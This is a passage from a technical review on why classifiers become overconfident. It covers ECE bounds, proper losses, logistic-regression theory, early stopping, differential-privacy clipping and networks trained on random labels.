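If confidence goes to 1 on every test input, all predictions fall into one bin with a mean confidence of 1, so test ECE equals test error. The vision transformer fell slightly short of this limit, perhaps because training was finite or because of the binning.

The test error is also a ceiling well before the limit. If a network is overconfident in every bin, the absolute values in the ECE formula can go, and the sum collapses:

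$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\big(\mathrm{conf}(B_m) - \mathrm{acc}(B_m)\big) = c - a \;\leq\; 1 - a$$

Here $c$ is the mean confidence and $a$ is the accuracy, so $1 - a$ is the error. The ECE can exceed the error only when the network is underconfident. For example, a network that is always right with a confidence of 0.6 has an error of 0 and an ECE of 0.4.

At interpolation the training error is zero, so the error gap equals the test error. If train ECE is also near zero, the calibration gap nearly equals the test ECE. The second claim then means that test ECE is no larger than test error, which is true of any network that is overconfident in every bin. Points from late in training agree with the claim, but this is weak evidence for it because their agreement was almost guaranteed.

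Arithmetic does a good deal of the work earlier in training too. Train ECE is at least the difference between mean training confidence and training accuracy, because absolute differences cannot average out to less than the overall difference. For a network that is overconfident in every test bin, it follows that

$$\text{test ECE} - \text{train ECE} \;\leq\; (a_{\text{train}} - a_{\text{test}}) - (c_{\text{train}} - c_{\text{test}})$$

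The first bracket is the error gap, and the second is the fall in confidence from training to test data. If confidence is no higher on test images than on training images, the test ECE cannot exceed the train ECE by more than the error gap. In the experiments, real networks meet conditions like these, or at least behave as if they did.

A network can be less well calibrated on test data than on training data even when its accuracy is the same on both. Suppose it makes half its predictions with confidence 0.9 and half with 0.7. On training data it is right 90% and 70% of the time, respectively, but on test data it is right 80% of the time in both groups. Accuracy is 80% on both sets, so there is no error gap, yet train ECE is 0 and test ECE is 0.10. No network in the experiments behaved this way.

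The error gap sets an upper bound on how overconfident a network can become, but that bound can be loose, and the choice of loss strongly affects how overconfident the network is within it. Focal loss cut the ResNet-50's ECE sharply with almost no change in test error.

### Why training data should look calibrated

The first claim is more surprising because it covers networks that still make many mistakes on their training images. Part of the explanation is that cross-entropy is a proper loss, so its expected value is lowest when the prediction equals the true probability. If 80% of the examples in a group belong to a class, the best single prediction for the group is 0.8. But a real network can represent only some functions, and training may not find the best of them.

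Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, showed that a much weaker condition than finding the best function is enough. They consider problems with two classes, labelled 0 and 1, and a model that outputs a probability $f(x)$ for class 1. A post-processing function replaces each output $v$ with another value that depends only on $v$. The post-processing gap, pGap, is the largest reduction in loss that such a function can achieve, provided that the adjustment varies gradually with $v$. For squared loss they proved

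$$\mathrm{smCE}^2 \;\leq\; \mathrm{pGap} \;\leq\; 2\,\mathrm{smCE}$$

where smCE, the smooth calibration error, is the largest average of $(y - f(x))\,\eta(f(x))$ over all functions $\eta$ with values between −1 and 1 and a slope of at most 1. So a model is nearly calibrated exactly when no simple adjustment of its outputs would reduce its loss by much, however far it is from the best possible model.

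If a model predicts 0.9 for every member of a group in which 80% belong to class 1, its squared loss is 0.17. Changing every 0.9 to 0.8 lowers the loss to 0.16, so the post-processing gap is 0.01. The smooth calibration error is 0.1, whose square is also 0.01. A similar theorem covers cross-entropy, with the adjustment applied to the logit.

The theorem uses smooth calibration error because exact ECE is discontinuous, as *$L_2$-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (2025) notes. The model that answers 0.5 for every dog and every cat has an ECE of zero. If it instead gives every dog a 0.51 probability of being a dog and every cat a 0.49 probability of being a dog, its ECE without binning jumps to 0.49, though each output has changed by only 0.01. Its smooth calibration error is only about 0.005.

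Błasiok and colleagues' theorem holds for any distribution of examples, including the training set itself. A model is therefore calibrated on its training set if simple adjustments to its outputs would no longer reduce the loss much. They argue informally that training usually reaches this point, because a few extra layers can carry out any such adjustment and gradient descent should find it. This would explain how train ECE can be low long before training error is. The argument is heuristic, though, and fails for models that cannot make the adjustment. For example, if one class is spread evenly over the interval from −3 to 1 and the other from −1 to 3, the true probability of the second class rises in steps from 0 to 0.5 to 1. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve, so it is miscalibrated even on the distribution it was fitted to.

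A network can be calibrated on test data only if no blanket change to its confidence would lower its test loss. Training on fresh images reduces this loss directly, because each step lowers the loss on images the network has not seen before. When images are reused, training keeps lowering the training loss even when a blanket reduction in confidence would lower the test loss. Błasiok and colleagues use this difference to explain why classifiers that interpolated small datasets were badly calibrated, while newer ones trained on huge datasets often are not. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) extends the explanation to language models, whose developers stop training before the test loss rises.

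A later experiment suggests that networks do not always stay calibrated on their training data throughout training. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* reports that train ECE in a small fully connected network on CIFAR-10 started low, rose in mid-training and then fell. With mean squared error instead of cross-entropy, ECE rose and stayed high.

### What theory guarantees about the gap

The second term of the decomposition has its own theory, again mostly for two classes. Futami and Fujisawa proved that, with $n$ training examples, an equally large test set and $B$ bins, the expected calibration gap is at most

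$$\sqrt{\frac{8\,(I + B \ln 2)}{n}}$$

where $I$ measures how much the difference between the two ECEs reveals about which examples were in the training set. With 10,000 examples and 15 bins, the bound is 0.09 even if $I$ is zero. In their experiments on images of handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, it fell below 1 for suitable numbers of bins. That makes it informative in the technical sense, because ECE cannot exceed 1, but it is a long way from the size of gap that matters in practice.

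Their bound also doesn't establish when train ECE will be small. Futami and Nitanda (2025), in *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error*, show that the smooth calibration error on new data is at most the error on training data plus a term that grows with the range of functions the model can represent, and they bound both parts. In their bounds for certain wide two-layer networks, the first part shrinks with the square root of the number of training steps and the second grows with it. More training therefore first improves the guarantee and then weakens it, much as the vision transformer's test ECE stayed low and later rose. The comparison is loose because the results assume that a margin separates the classes, and the conditions that make the calibration error small also make the test error small, whereas the vision transformer's overconfidence came from the mistakes it kept making.

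Kulynych, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is What You Get*, use a more general approach based on a property called distributional generalisation. A training method has this property at level $\delta$ if the average of any quantity between 0 and 1, computed from an example and the trained model, differs by at most $\delta$ between training examples and new ones. A slightly stronger version implies that the expected binned calibration errors on training and new data differ by at most $\delta/\tau$, where $\tau$ is the bin width. With $\delta = 0.01$ and bins of width 0.1, the difference is at most 0.1.

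This connects calibration to memorisation more directly than the other bounds do. Kulynych and colleagues note that $\delta$ is equivalent to the success of the best attack at distinguishing training examples from unseen ones. If no attack can distinguish them using the model's behaviour, the model's calibration must carry over to unseen data. However, the theorem is of little use for an interpolating network. The correctness of a prediction is a quantity between 0 and 1, and its average differs between training and test data by the error gap, so $\delta$ is at least that large. With ten bins, the theorem's bound is then at least ten times the error gap. The second claim of Carrell and colleagues is far tighter than any bound in these theorems.

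### Overconfident on training data as well

On this account, training methods that limit memorisation should give a small calibration gap, but the resulting models can still be poorly calibrated. *A Closer Look at the Calibration of Differentially Private Learners* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) found poor calibration in models trained with differential privacy, which limits memorisation.

Differential privacy guarantees that adding or removing one training example barely changes the probability of producing any particular model. The usual method clips each example's gradient to a maximum length and adds random noise at every training step. Smaller values of the parameter $\varepsilon$ make the guarantee stricter. Zhang and colleagues used $\varepsilon = 8$ to fine-tune RoBERTa, a pre-trained language model, on four text classification tasks. They tracked ECE during training on one of these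 tasks, QNLI, and found that train and test ECE stayed closer together than in ordinary training, but both were high.

| Task | Private: test error | Private: ECE | Ordinary: test error | Ordinary: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.172 | 0.166 | 0.136 | 0.070 |
| QNLI | 0.150 | 0.149 | 0.086 | 0.028 |
| QQP | 0.132 | 0.130 | 0.096 | 0.089 |
| SST-2 | 0.108 | 0.105 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

In the private columns, ECE almost equals test error, which is the limit derived above, and on MNLI the model did give nearly all its predictions a confidence of about 1. The vision transformer came close to that limit by fitting its training set. The private models came close without fitting theirs, so extreme overconfidence on held-out data is not in itself a sign of memorisation.

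The small gap on QNLI is more an empirical finding than a consequence of the privacy guarantee. By Kulynych and colleagues' formula, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ guarantees distributional generalisation with $\delta$ of about 0.05, but $\varepsilon = 8$ guarantees it only with $\delta$ of about 0.999, which is almost no guarantee.

Carrell and colleagues wrote that neither claim is universally true, and that they could not yet define the "most" settings in which the claims hold or say how close to zero train ECE has to be. The private models are an exception to the first claim, and clipping seems to be the reason. When Zhang and colleagues added noise without clipping, accuracy was high and ECE was low. The difference in ECE remained when they stopped ordinary training early to match the private models' accuracy to within one percentage point, so lower accuracy was not the cause.

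A simplified calculation suggests how clipping could do this. Suppose 80% of a group of examples belong to class 1, and each example's pull on the logit equals the distance between its label and the predicted probability $p$. The upward pull is $0.8(1-p)$ and the downward pull is $0.2p$, so they balance at $p = 0.8$, which is calibrated. If every pull is clipped at 0.1, the minority can pull down with at most 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, and the balance moves to $p = 0.975$. Clipping weakens the pull of the examples on which the model is confidently wrong, which are the ones that hold its confidence down. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with logistic regression on artificial data, raising the clipping limit from 0.1 to 1 and 10 hardly changed accuracy but substantially improved calibration.

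## Logistic regression: overconfidence with and without memorisation

Logistic regression is the simplest classifier that trains on cross-entropy, so simple that researchers can prove when it becomes overconfident. For two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$, the model multiplies each of $d$ input features by a weight, adds up the results to get a single logit $w \cdot x$, and turns that into a probability for class $+1$:

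$$p(x) = \sigma(w\cdot x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-w\cdot x}}$$

The last layer of a two-class network does the same calculation. The direction of the weight vector $w$ alone determines the predicted classes. Its length, or norm, $\|w\|$ affects only the confidence, since doubling it doubles every logit. A logistic regression is therefore overconfident when its norm is too large for the quality of its direction.

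Most of the proofs below assume that the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution and that each label is drawn at random from a logistic model with a true weight vector $w^*$. An input with a 0.7 probability of the label $+1$ gets the label $-1$ in 30% of draws, so even the true weights misclassify some examples. Researchers call such a problem well-specified because the fitted model has the same form as the process that produced the labels.

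### More features than examples

Logistic regression with at least as many features as examples can generally fit any labels, even random ones. This is because the $n$ equations that set each training logit to a chosen value have a solution as long as no training input is a weighted sum of the others. If the labels are noisy, fitting them all means memorising the noise.

Training data are separable if some weight vector $w_s$ puts every example on the correct side of the boundary. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, give a short proof that on such data the weights grow without limit. Let $m_i = y_i\,(w\cdot x_i)$ be the true margin of example $i$. The slope of the total training loss $L$ in the direction $w_s$ is

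$$w_s\cdot\nabla L(w) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma(-m_i)\; y_i\,(w_s\cdot x_i)$$

The factor $\sigma(-m_i)$ is the probability that the model gives to the wrong class, which is positive for any finite weights, and $y_i\,(w_s\cdot x_i)$ is positive because $w_s$ separates the data. The slope is therefore negative everywhere, so the loss has no minimum at any finite $w$. But gradient descent with small enough steps always brings the gradient to zero, which here requires every $\sigma(-m_i)$ to go to zero. Every training margin therefore goes to infinity, and so does the norm of $w$.

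Soudry and colleagues also worked out how fast this happens. After $t$ steps the weights are $\hat{w}\log t$ plus a remainder that grows much more slowly, if at all. Here $\hat{w}$ is the shortest vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. It points in the max-margin direction, which keeps the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Ignoring the remainder, the nearest examples have a margin of about 6.9 after 1,000 steps and 13.8 after a million, and the training loss falls in proportion to $1/t$.

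If a new example lies on the wrong side of the boundary, half as far from it as the nearest training examples, its loss is about 3.5 after 1,000 steps and 6.9 after a million. The average test loss therefore rises slowly but without limit, even as the error rate settles. The residual networks on CIFAR also showed rising test loss with steady or falling error. The direction of the weight vector approaches its limit at a rate of only $1/\log t$, so predicted classes can keep improving long after the training loss has become tiny.

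### Calibration at convergence

Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, asked what this growth does to calibration when the labels are noisy. They assume Gaussian inputs and a well-specified problem, and they are mainly interested in cases with at least as many features as examples. Their measure of calibration error is the mean squared distance between the model's probability and the true one:

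$$\mathcal{C}(w) = \mathbb{E}\big[\big(\sigma(w\cdot x) - \Pr(y=+1\mid x)\big)^2\big]$$

This is stricter than calibration in the usual sense. A small $\mathcal{C}$ guarantees good calibration, but a calibrated model can still have a positive, even large, $\mathcal{C}$ if it is uninformative.

Wu and colleagues proved that if the norm of the weights goes to infinity while their direction converges, the expected cross-entropy on new data goes to infinity and the calibration error $\mathcal{C}$ stays above $e^{-cs}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the true logit and $c$ is a constant greater than 1. Gradient descent on separable data meets both conditions.

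Because $\mathcal{C}$ is so strict, the second result alone does not show that the model is miscalibrated in the usual sense, but a simpler argument does. As the norm grows, confidence goes to 1 on nearly every input, so the ECE approaches the test error, as it did for the vision transformer that reused its images. With noisy labels, the test error cannot fall below the error of the true weights.

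Wu and colleagues illustrate their results with 1,000 training examples and 2,000 features. The features have variances of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and the true weights are 1 for the first hundred features and 0 for the rest. The true weights misclassify about 29% of new examples, so at convergence the ECE would be at least 0.29. Early in training, the expected cross-entropy and the error rate came close to their best possible values, but both rose again as gradient descent began to interpolate.

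The theorem holds for any direction, even the true one, so a model with a perfect boundary would still become overconfident if its norm went to infinity. Overconfidence arises because, once a model fits the noisy labels, no training loss limits its norm. Memorised noise can also make the boundary worse, but overconfidence does not depend on that.

### Stopping before convergence

Stopping the same training run earlier avoids the problem. In the simplest version, gradient descent stops as soon as its training loss is no higher than that of the true weights. (If the true weight vector is infinitely long, a truncated version takes its place.) Wu and colleagues proved that the expected cross-entropy of the stopped model approaches the best possible value as the number of examples grows. This holds for every problem that meets their assumptions, however many features it has. Calibration follows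 from

$$\text{excess error} \;\leq\; 2\sqrt{\mathcal{C}(w)} \;\leq\; \sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\text{excess cross-entropy}}$$

where "excess" means the amount above the best possible value. If the excess cross-entropy vanishes, so do the calibration error and the excess error.

The proof relies on a limit on how far gradient descent can move before it stops. Until the training loss drops below that of the true weights $w^*$, the current weights are never further from $w^*$ than the starting point was. The weights start at zero, so their norm just before stopping is at most $2\|w^*\|$. With enough training examples, the training loss of weights with limited norm is a good estimate of their expected loss on new data, so a low training loss implies a low test loss.

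Nobody can apply this rule directly because it requires knowing $w^*$. Wu and colleagues present it as a guarantee for an optimally tuned stopping time. In practice, people look for that time using held-out data.

Early stopping has much the same effect as an explicit penalty on the squared norm. Wu and colleagues compared the weights after $t$ steps of size $\eta$ with those that minimise the training loss plus $\|w\|^2/(2\eta t)$. The two weight vectors are at most 45 degrees apart, and the ratio of their norms is between 0.585 and 3.415. The match is loose, but it holds at every step and for any smooth, convex loss. This similarity is consistent with Guo and colleagues' finding that stronger weight decay improved the calibration of a ResNet.

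Interpolation can also make the predicted classes less accurate. Wu and colleagues proved that, for certain problems with $n$ training examples and roughly $n \ln n$ features, only a few of which matter, every interpolating linear classifier has an excess error of at least a constant times $1/\sqrt{\ln n}$. Halving this bound requires raising the number of examples to its fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion.

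Buna, Liu and Rebeschini (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification*, proved a similar result for inputs in two Gaussian clusters, with a fixed share of the labels flipped at random. Stopping gradient descent once the weight norm reaches $4\|w^*\|$ gives an excess error that shrinks as fast as any method can achieve, for example like $n^{-2/3}$ when the feature variances fall as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. With about $n\log n$ features, the excess error of interpolating classifiers is at least of order $1/\log n$. These results concern only error rates, and the stopping rule requires knowing the true weights.

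### More examples than features

In *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) examined the opposite case, in which examples far outnumber features. The training data are then not separable, so the loss has a minimum at finite weights and the model cannot fit all the noisy labels. If interpolation were the only source of overconfidence, such a model should be calibrated.

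They proved that the fitted model is overconfident at every probability between 0.5 and 1 when the number of examples $n$ and the number of features $d$ grow with a fixed, small ratio $d/n$. Their setting is again well-specified, with independent Gaussian features of equal variance, and the model minimises cross-entropy without regularisation. The excess confidence is roughly proportional to $d/n$, so doubling the number of examples about halves it.

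The proof starts from an exact formula. Take all new inputs to which the model gives a probability $p$ for class $+1$. The share of them that really belong to class $+1$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_Z\!\left[\sigma\!\left(\frac{\|w^*\|}{\|\hat{w}\|}\cos\theta\;\sigma^{-1}(p) + \|w^*\|\sin\theta\; Z\right)\right]$$

where $\hat{w}$ now stands for the fitted weights, $\theta$ is the angle between them and the true weights, $\sigma^{-1}(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ is the logit for probability $p$, and $Z$ is a standard Gaussian variable. Subtracting this share from $p$ gives the calibration error at that level. The first term inside $\sigma$ is the part of the true logit that the model's own logit determines. The second is the part that depends on features, or combinations of features, that the model ignores because its direction is slightly off.

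Suppose the true norm is 2, the fitted norm is 2.5 and the cosine of the angle is 0.95. At $p = 0.9$ the model's logit is 2.197. The first term is 0.8 × 0.95 × 2.197 = 1.67, and the second is a Gaussian variable with a standard deviation of 2 × 0.312 = 0.62. Averaging $\sigma$ of their sum over the Gaussian variable gives 0.825, so when this model gives a probability of 90%, it is right about 82.5% of the time.

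The same formula shows how much of the error comes from the norm and how much from the direction.

| Fitted norm | Cosine | True frequency at $p = 0.9$ | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 1 | 0.853 | 0.047 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.875 | 0.025 |
| 2.5 | 0.95 | 0.825 | 0.075 |

A model with the correct norm but a slightly wrong direction is still overconfident. The inputs to which it gives probability 0.9 have true logits scattered around a typical value. Because $\sigma$ flattens at the top, the inputs with lower true logits reduce the average true probability more than those with higher logits raise it. To be calibrated at 0.9 with a cosine of 0.95, the model would need a norm of about 1.78, which is below the true norm. Minimising the training loss tends to give a norm above the true norm.

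Bai and colleagues checked the theory with 100 features and between 400 and 10,000 examples. The model was overconfident at every sample size, more so with fewer examples, and the average curves were almost identical to the predicted ones. A five-class version trained on half of CIFAR-10 (25,000 images with 3,072 pixel values each) was also overconfident. Because real labels do not follow a logistic model, the researchers repeated the test with labels drawn from the fitted model, and the overconfidence was more severe.

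The result is about problems with many features. If the number of features $d$ stays fixed while the number of examples $n$ grows, the calibration error at a given level is mostly chance variation of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ and is about equally likely to be positive or negative. The systematic part of the error is noticeable only when $d$ grows along with $n$.

### An exception with underconfidence

Overconfidence in this setting depends on the shape of $\sigma$. Bai and colleagues replaced it with other S-shaped curves in both the label-generating process and the model, and chose a matching loss to keep the problem well-specified. For small $d/n$, the model is overconfident wherever the curve bends downwards, as the logistic curve does at every probability above 0.5.

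To get underconfidence they used a curve very close to

$$\sigma_u(z) = \frac12 + \frac{z-\sin z}{4\pi}\quad\text{for } |z|\le 2\pi$$

which is 0 below this range and 1 above it. For logits between 0 and $\pi$ the curve bends upwards, so inputs with higher true logits now raise the average more than inputs with lower ones reduce it. With this curve, the part of the fitted weights that lies along the true direction also comes out slightly too small, which weakens the pull towards overconfidence. At small logits, the upward bend outweighs what remains of that pull. In simulations with a true norm of 1, the model was underconfident for probabilities between 0.50 and 0.51.

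That range is narrow, but the curve is so flat near zero that about two thirds of the inputs fall within it or its mirror image below 0.5. The underconfidence is tiny, though, and people don't use this curve. Underconfidence also cannot occur at every confidence level, because any curve that levels off at 1 must bend downwards somewhere. The exception is mainly useful because it proves that a well-specified model with plenty of data need not be overconfident everywhere.

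### How training logits differ from test logits

These results describe predictions on new inputs. In *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025) worked out how the logits on training examples differ from those on new inputs. In their model, the inputs form two Gaussian clusters, one per class, and one class may be much rarer than the other. The numbers of examples and features grow together.

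For separable data they analysed the max-margin classifier, with its norm fixed at 1. On new examples, the true margins within each class follow a Gaussian distribution. On training examples, they follow the same distribution except that every value below a threshold $\kappa$ moves up to $\kappa$:

$$m_{\text{train}} = \max\{\kappa,\; m_{\text{test}}\}$$

The equation relates the two distributions, not the margins of particular examples. Margins above $\kappa$ have the same distribution in training and testing. Overfitting affects only the lower end, where training examples that would otherwise have been misclassified, or classified correctly by less than $\kappa$, all have a margin of exactly $\kappa$. A training example at this threshold may therefore be one that the model has memorised or one that it would have classified correctly anyway, and the two cannot be distinguished by their logits.

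The effect is worse for the rare class. Moving its examples takes little adjustment because there are few of them, so the boundary ends up closer to the centre of their cluster. Suppose the average test margin is 0.4 for the rare class and 2.0 for the common one, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 0.5. Then 54% of the rare class's training examples and 7% of the common class's are at the threshold. Test error is 34% for the rare class and 2% for the common one, while training error is zero for both.

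Lyu and colleagues found the same distributions when they trained linear classifiers on real data, including gene activity in single cells, CIFAR-10 images of dogs and deer, and film reviews. For the images and reviews, a pre-trained network with frozen weights supplied the features. In simulations, calibration on new data worsened as one class became rarer, even after they shifted the boundary to treat both classes equally. Those calibration results depend on fixing the norm at 1, which gradient descent does not do.

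When the data are not separable, the change is milder. For ordinary logistic regression, a training margin has the same distribution as the solution of

$$m_{\text{train}} = m_{\text{test}} + \lambda\,\big(1-\sigma(m_{\text{train}})\big)$$

where the constant $\lambda$ is larger when there are fewer examples per feature. The bracket is the probability that the model gives to the wrong class, so the examples with the worst margins move the most. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a margin of −1 becomes −0.67, a margin of 3 becomes 3.02, and a margin of −0.1 becomes 0.13, which turns a wrong prediction into a right one. As the number of examples per feature falls, this gentle shift turns into the hard threshold of the separable case. Training and test logits therefore differ well before a model can interpolate.

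### The number of parameters and the dimension of the input

In Bai and colleagues' setting, overconfidence grows with $d/n$, but $d$ is both the number of input features and the number of weights. Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022) separated the two in *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models*. They passed the input through a layer of fixed random weights and a nonlinear function, then fitted a logistic regression to the outputs. This let them add parameters without changing the inputs or the number of examples. They used two examples per input dimension and labels so noisy that the best possible error was about 33%.

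With almost no regularisation, calibration at a confidence of 0.75 was worst near the interpolation threshold, the number of parameters at which the training data become separable. The model was overconfident by 0.25 there, so its predictions at that confidence were no better than chance. With more parameters, calibration improved again. The test error had a similar peak before falling a second time, a pattern known as double descent.

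The value of 0.25 follows from Bai and colleagues' formula. As the fitted norm goes to infinity, the first term inside $\sigma$ vanishes and the true frequency at any stated probability goes to 0.5, so the overconfidence at 0.75 goes to 0.25. Without regularisation, the norm would be infinite everywhere beyond the threshold, and the overconfidence at 0.75 would stay at 0.25 however many parameters the model had. The improvement must therefore depend on the slight regularisation that keeps the norm finite.

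Choosing the regularisation strength to minimise the test error removed the peak in the error but not the peak in miscalibration, and the model remained overconfident throughout. Choosing it to minimise the test loss gave better calibration, and the model went from overconfident to underconfident as it gained parameters. Dividing the logits by a fitted temperature removed the peak in miscalibration and reduced the calibration error to around 0.1 percentage points.

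When regularisation is weak enough, every model beyond the threshold fits all the labels in the same noisy data. By Nikolaou's theorem, these models all memorise the same amount of label noise. Their calibration still varies with the number of parameters, so the amount of noise a model memorises does not determine how overconfident it is.

### Whether memorisation is necessary or sufficient

The model of Bai and colleagues is overconfident without interpolating, so interpolation is not necessary for overconfidence. The model still memorises some examples, if memorising an example means predicting its label only because the model trained on it. In the equation for non-separable data, margins between $-\lambda/2$ and 0 become positive in training. The same constant $\lambda$ appears in Bai and colleagues' equations, where it is proportional to $d/n$ when that ratio is small. With a true norm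 of 1 and 100 examples per feature, $\lambda$ is about 0.05. If the equation also describes how each example affects its own margin, the model has memorised about 1% of its training examples, all close to the boundary.

Memorisation in this weak sense and overconfidence both shrink in proportion to $d/n$, because both arise from estimating many weights from limited data. This shared scaling does not show that one causes the other. In the formula, overconfidence depends only on the norm and direction of the fitted weights, so a model with the same weights would be equally overconfident however they were obtained.

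A model of the wrong form shows more clearly that overconfidence does not require memorisation. Suppose 10% of the labels in Buna and colleagues' data are flipped at random. The true probability of a class then never exceeds 0.9, even far from the boundary. The best logistic regression for this problem has a weight vector with the right direction and a finite norm, so it gives probabilities above 0.9 to inputs far enough from the boundary. These predictions are overconfident even with unlimited data, when no single example has any influence.

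Interpolation does not by itself make a classifier overconfident either. If a classifier has fitted every noisy label, multiplying its weights by a small positive number can make its confidence as low as one likes, and it will still predict every training label correctly. Li and Sur (2025), in *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification*, proved that for Gaussian inputs, remapping the logits based on the angle between the fitted and true weights makes the classifier calibrated on new inputs. The larger the angle, the closer the remapping pulls the probabilities to the overall frequency of the class. If the two classes are symmetric and the angle is less than 90 degrees, the remapping does not change any predicted class.

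The angle can be estimated from the data. In a simulation with 1,000 examples and 2,000 features, they estimated the product that determines the angle as 0.436, against a true value of 0.453, and the remapped classifier was well calibrated. They also tested remapping with simulated labels on real features, taken from a frozen ResNet-34 for 300 CIFAR-10 images, with 512 features per image. Remapping cut the ECE from 0.124 to 0.020, but they supplied the true angle for this test because their estimate was unstable on real features.

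An interpolating classifier with this correction would be underconfident on its own training set, where its accuracy would be 100% and its average confidence much lower. Unregularised cross-entropy cannot produce such a classifier at convergence, because raising the confidence on any correctly classified training example lowers the loss. The proofs show that noisy labels, a model that can fit them all, and training that continues until the norm is very large are together sufficient for overconfidence on unseen data. Stopping early or penalising the norm removes the last of these conditions.

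### What carries over to deep networks

Part of the theory of separable data extends to deep networks. *Position* (2026) reports that in 2020 Lyu and Li extended the max-margin result to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. They also observed that margins kept growing in networks trained on CIFAR images after the training error had reached zero. But many residual networks are not homogeneous, and weight decay stops their weights from growing without limit.

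The formulas for the size of the overconfidence do not apply to deep networks. They treat the features as fixed, and Clarté and colleagues list the lack of feature learning as a limitation of their analysis. A deep network changes its features during training, so it can raise its logits without larger weights, as the ResNet-18 in Hedges's experiment apparently did. The ratio $d/n$ also has no obvious counterpart. A network with 20 million weights and 50,000 training images has 400 weights per image. Calibration error cannot exceed 1, so it could be proportional to this ratio only if the constant were very small. In the random-feature model, adding weights could even improve calibration.

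The source of the errors also differs. In the proofs, the labels are noisy, so even a model with a perfect boundary makes mistakes, and it is overconfident if it is nearly certain of every prediction. CIFAR-10 labels contain little noise, and a network with 95% test accuracy makes most of its mistakes because it has learned an imperfect boundary. A better boundary would therefore reduce the network's overconfidence at convergence, whereas in the noisy logistic problem that overconfidence could never fall below the error of the true weights.

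## Networks trained on random or uncertain labels

Researchers can study label noise in deep networks by adding it to an image dataset. In the extreme case, they make every label random, so a network can fit its training set only by memorising it. They then examine the network's predictions on new images.

### Random labels and random pixels

Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained three groups of 20 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, using all 50,000 training images. The first group trained on the true labels. For the second, they assigned each image one of the ten classes at random and gave all 20 networks the same random labels. For the third, they kept the labels but replaced every image with random pixels. Within each group, the networks differed only in their starting weights.

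When trained on true labels, the networks disagreed little on training or test images. When trained on random labels, they diverged for a while as they memorised, then agreed almost perfectly on the training images. On test images, each network grew more confident as training went on and the networks disagreed more, while accuracy stayed near chance (10%). Random pixels had the same effect, with even more disagreement.

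The memorising networks agreed on the training images but not on test images, so they cannot all have been giving each new image the label of the most similar training image under the same measure of similarity. In further experiments with random labels, the predicted class for a test image was uniformly distributed over the ten classes as the starting weights varied, so a confident prediction on an unseen image was close to a random draw.

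When labels are random over ten equally likely classes, the correct probability for every class is 0.1. A network with a mean confidence of 0.9 on test images would therefore have an ECE of about 0.8 or more.

### Spread between models and spread within a prediction

Attri and Guth measured disagreement with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For $M$ models with predictions $p_1, \dots, p_M$ and average prediction $\bar p$, it is the entropy of the average minus the average entropy:

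$$\mathrm{JSD} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

It is zero when all the models make the same prediction, however uncertain that prediction is. If ten models each give a probability of 0.91 to a different one of ten classes and 0.01 to each of the others, exactly one model is right, so their average accuracy is 0.1.

| | One model | Average of the ten |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.91 | 0.10 |
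| Accuracy | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.50 | 2.30 |
| Mean cross-entropy | 4.15 | 2.30 |

The divergence is 2.30 − 0.50 = 1.80 nats. A single model is overconfident by 0.81, but the average is calibrated. The predictions are diffuse only in that separately trained models give different answers. Each model is confident on its own, much as the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 gave low-entropy predictions even for test images it misclassified.

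Memorising networks undermine the common interpretation of average entropy as noise in the outcome and divergence as what the models have failed to learn. Random labels are pure noise, so ideal models would all have maximum entropy and would not disagree. The networks that memorised these labels instead moved towards low entropy and high disagreement.

Attri and Guth also compared the networks with a reference case in which 20 equally confident models each favour a class at random. Disagreement closely followed this reference on random pixels but stayed below it with random labels on natural images. The networks may share some response to natural images, or they may just not have been equally confident.

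### Noise in some of the labels

Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, studied a milder case. They merged the CIFAR-10 classes into animals and objects, relabelled 30% of the cats as objects, and trained a wide residual network until it fitted every label. On test images, the network classified roughly 30% of cats as objects, while its predictions for other animals were largely unaffected. Nakkiran and Bansal compare such a network to a sampler, because it behaves as if it drew a label from the true distribution rather than predicting the most likely one.

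Reproducing the label noise in predictions makes overconfidence worse. If new cats are also labelled "animal" at random 70% of the time, a classifier that always answers "animal" is right 70% of the time. One that answers "animal" for a random 70% of cats is right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. If both have a confidence of 1 in every answer, the first is overconfident by 0.30 and the second by 0.42. A classifier with a perfect boundary would still be overconfident by 0.30, as in the logistic problem, and sampling adds the other 0.12. The confidence of 1 is an assumption, because Nakkiran and Bansal looked only at predicted classes, but interpolating networks tend to come close to it.

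### Outcomes with known probabilities

Some labels are uncertain by nature. Two patients with identical scans may have different outcomes, so the best prediction is a probability. Researchers normally cannot check such a probability, because they see only whether each patient survived. For *Deep Probability Estimation*, Liu, Kaku and colleagues (2022) therefore built a dataset in which they knew the true probabilities.

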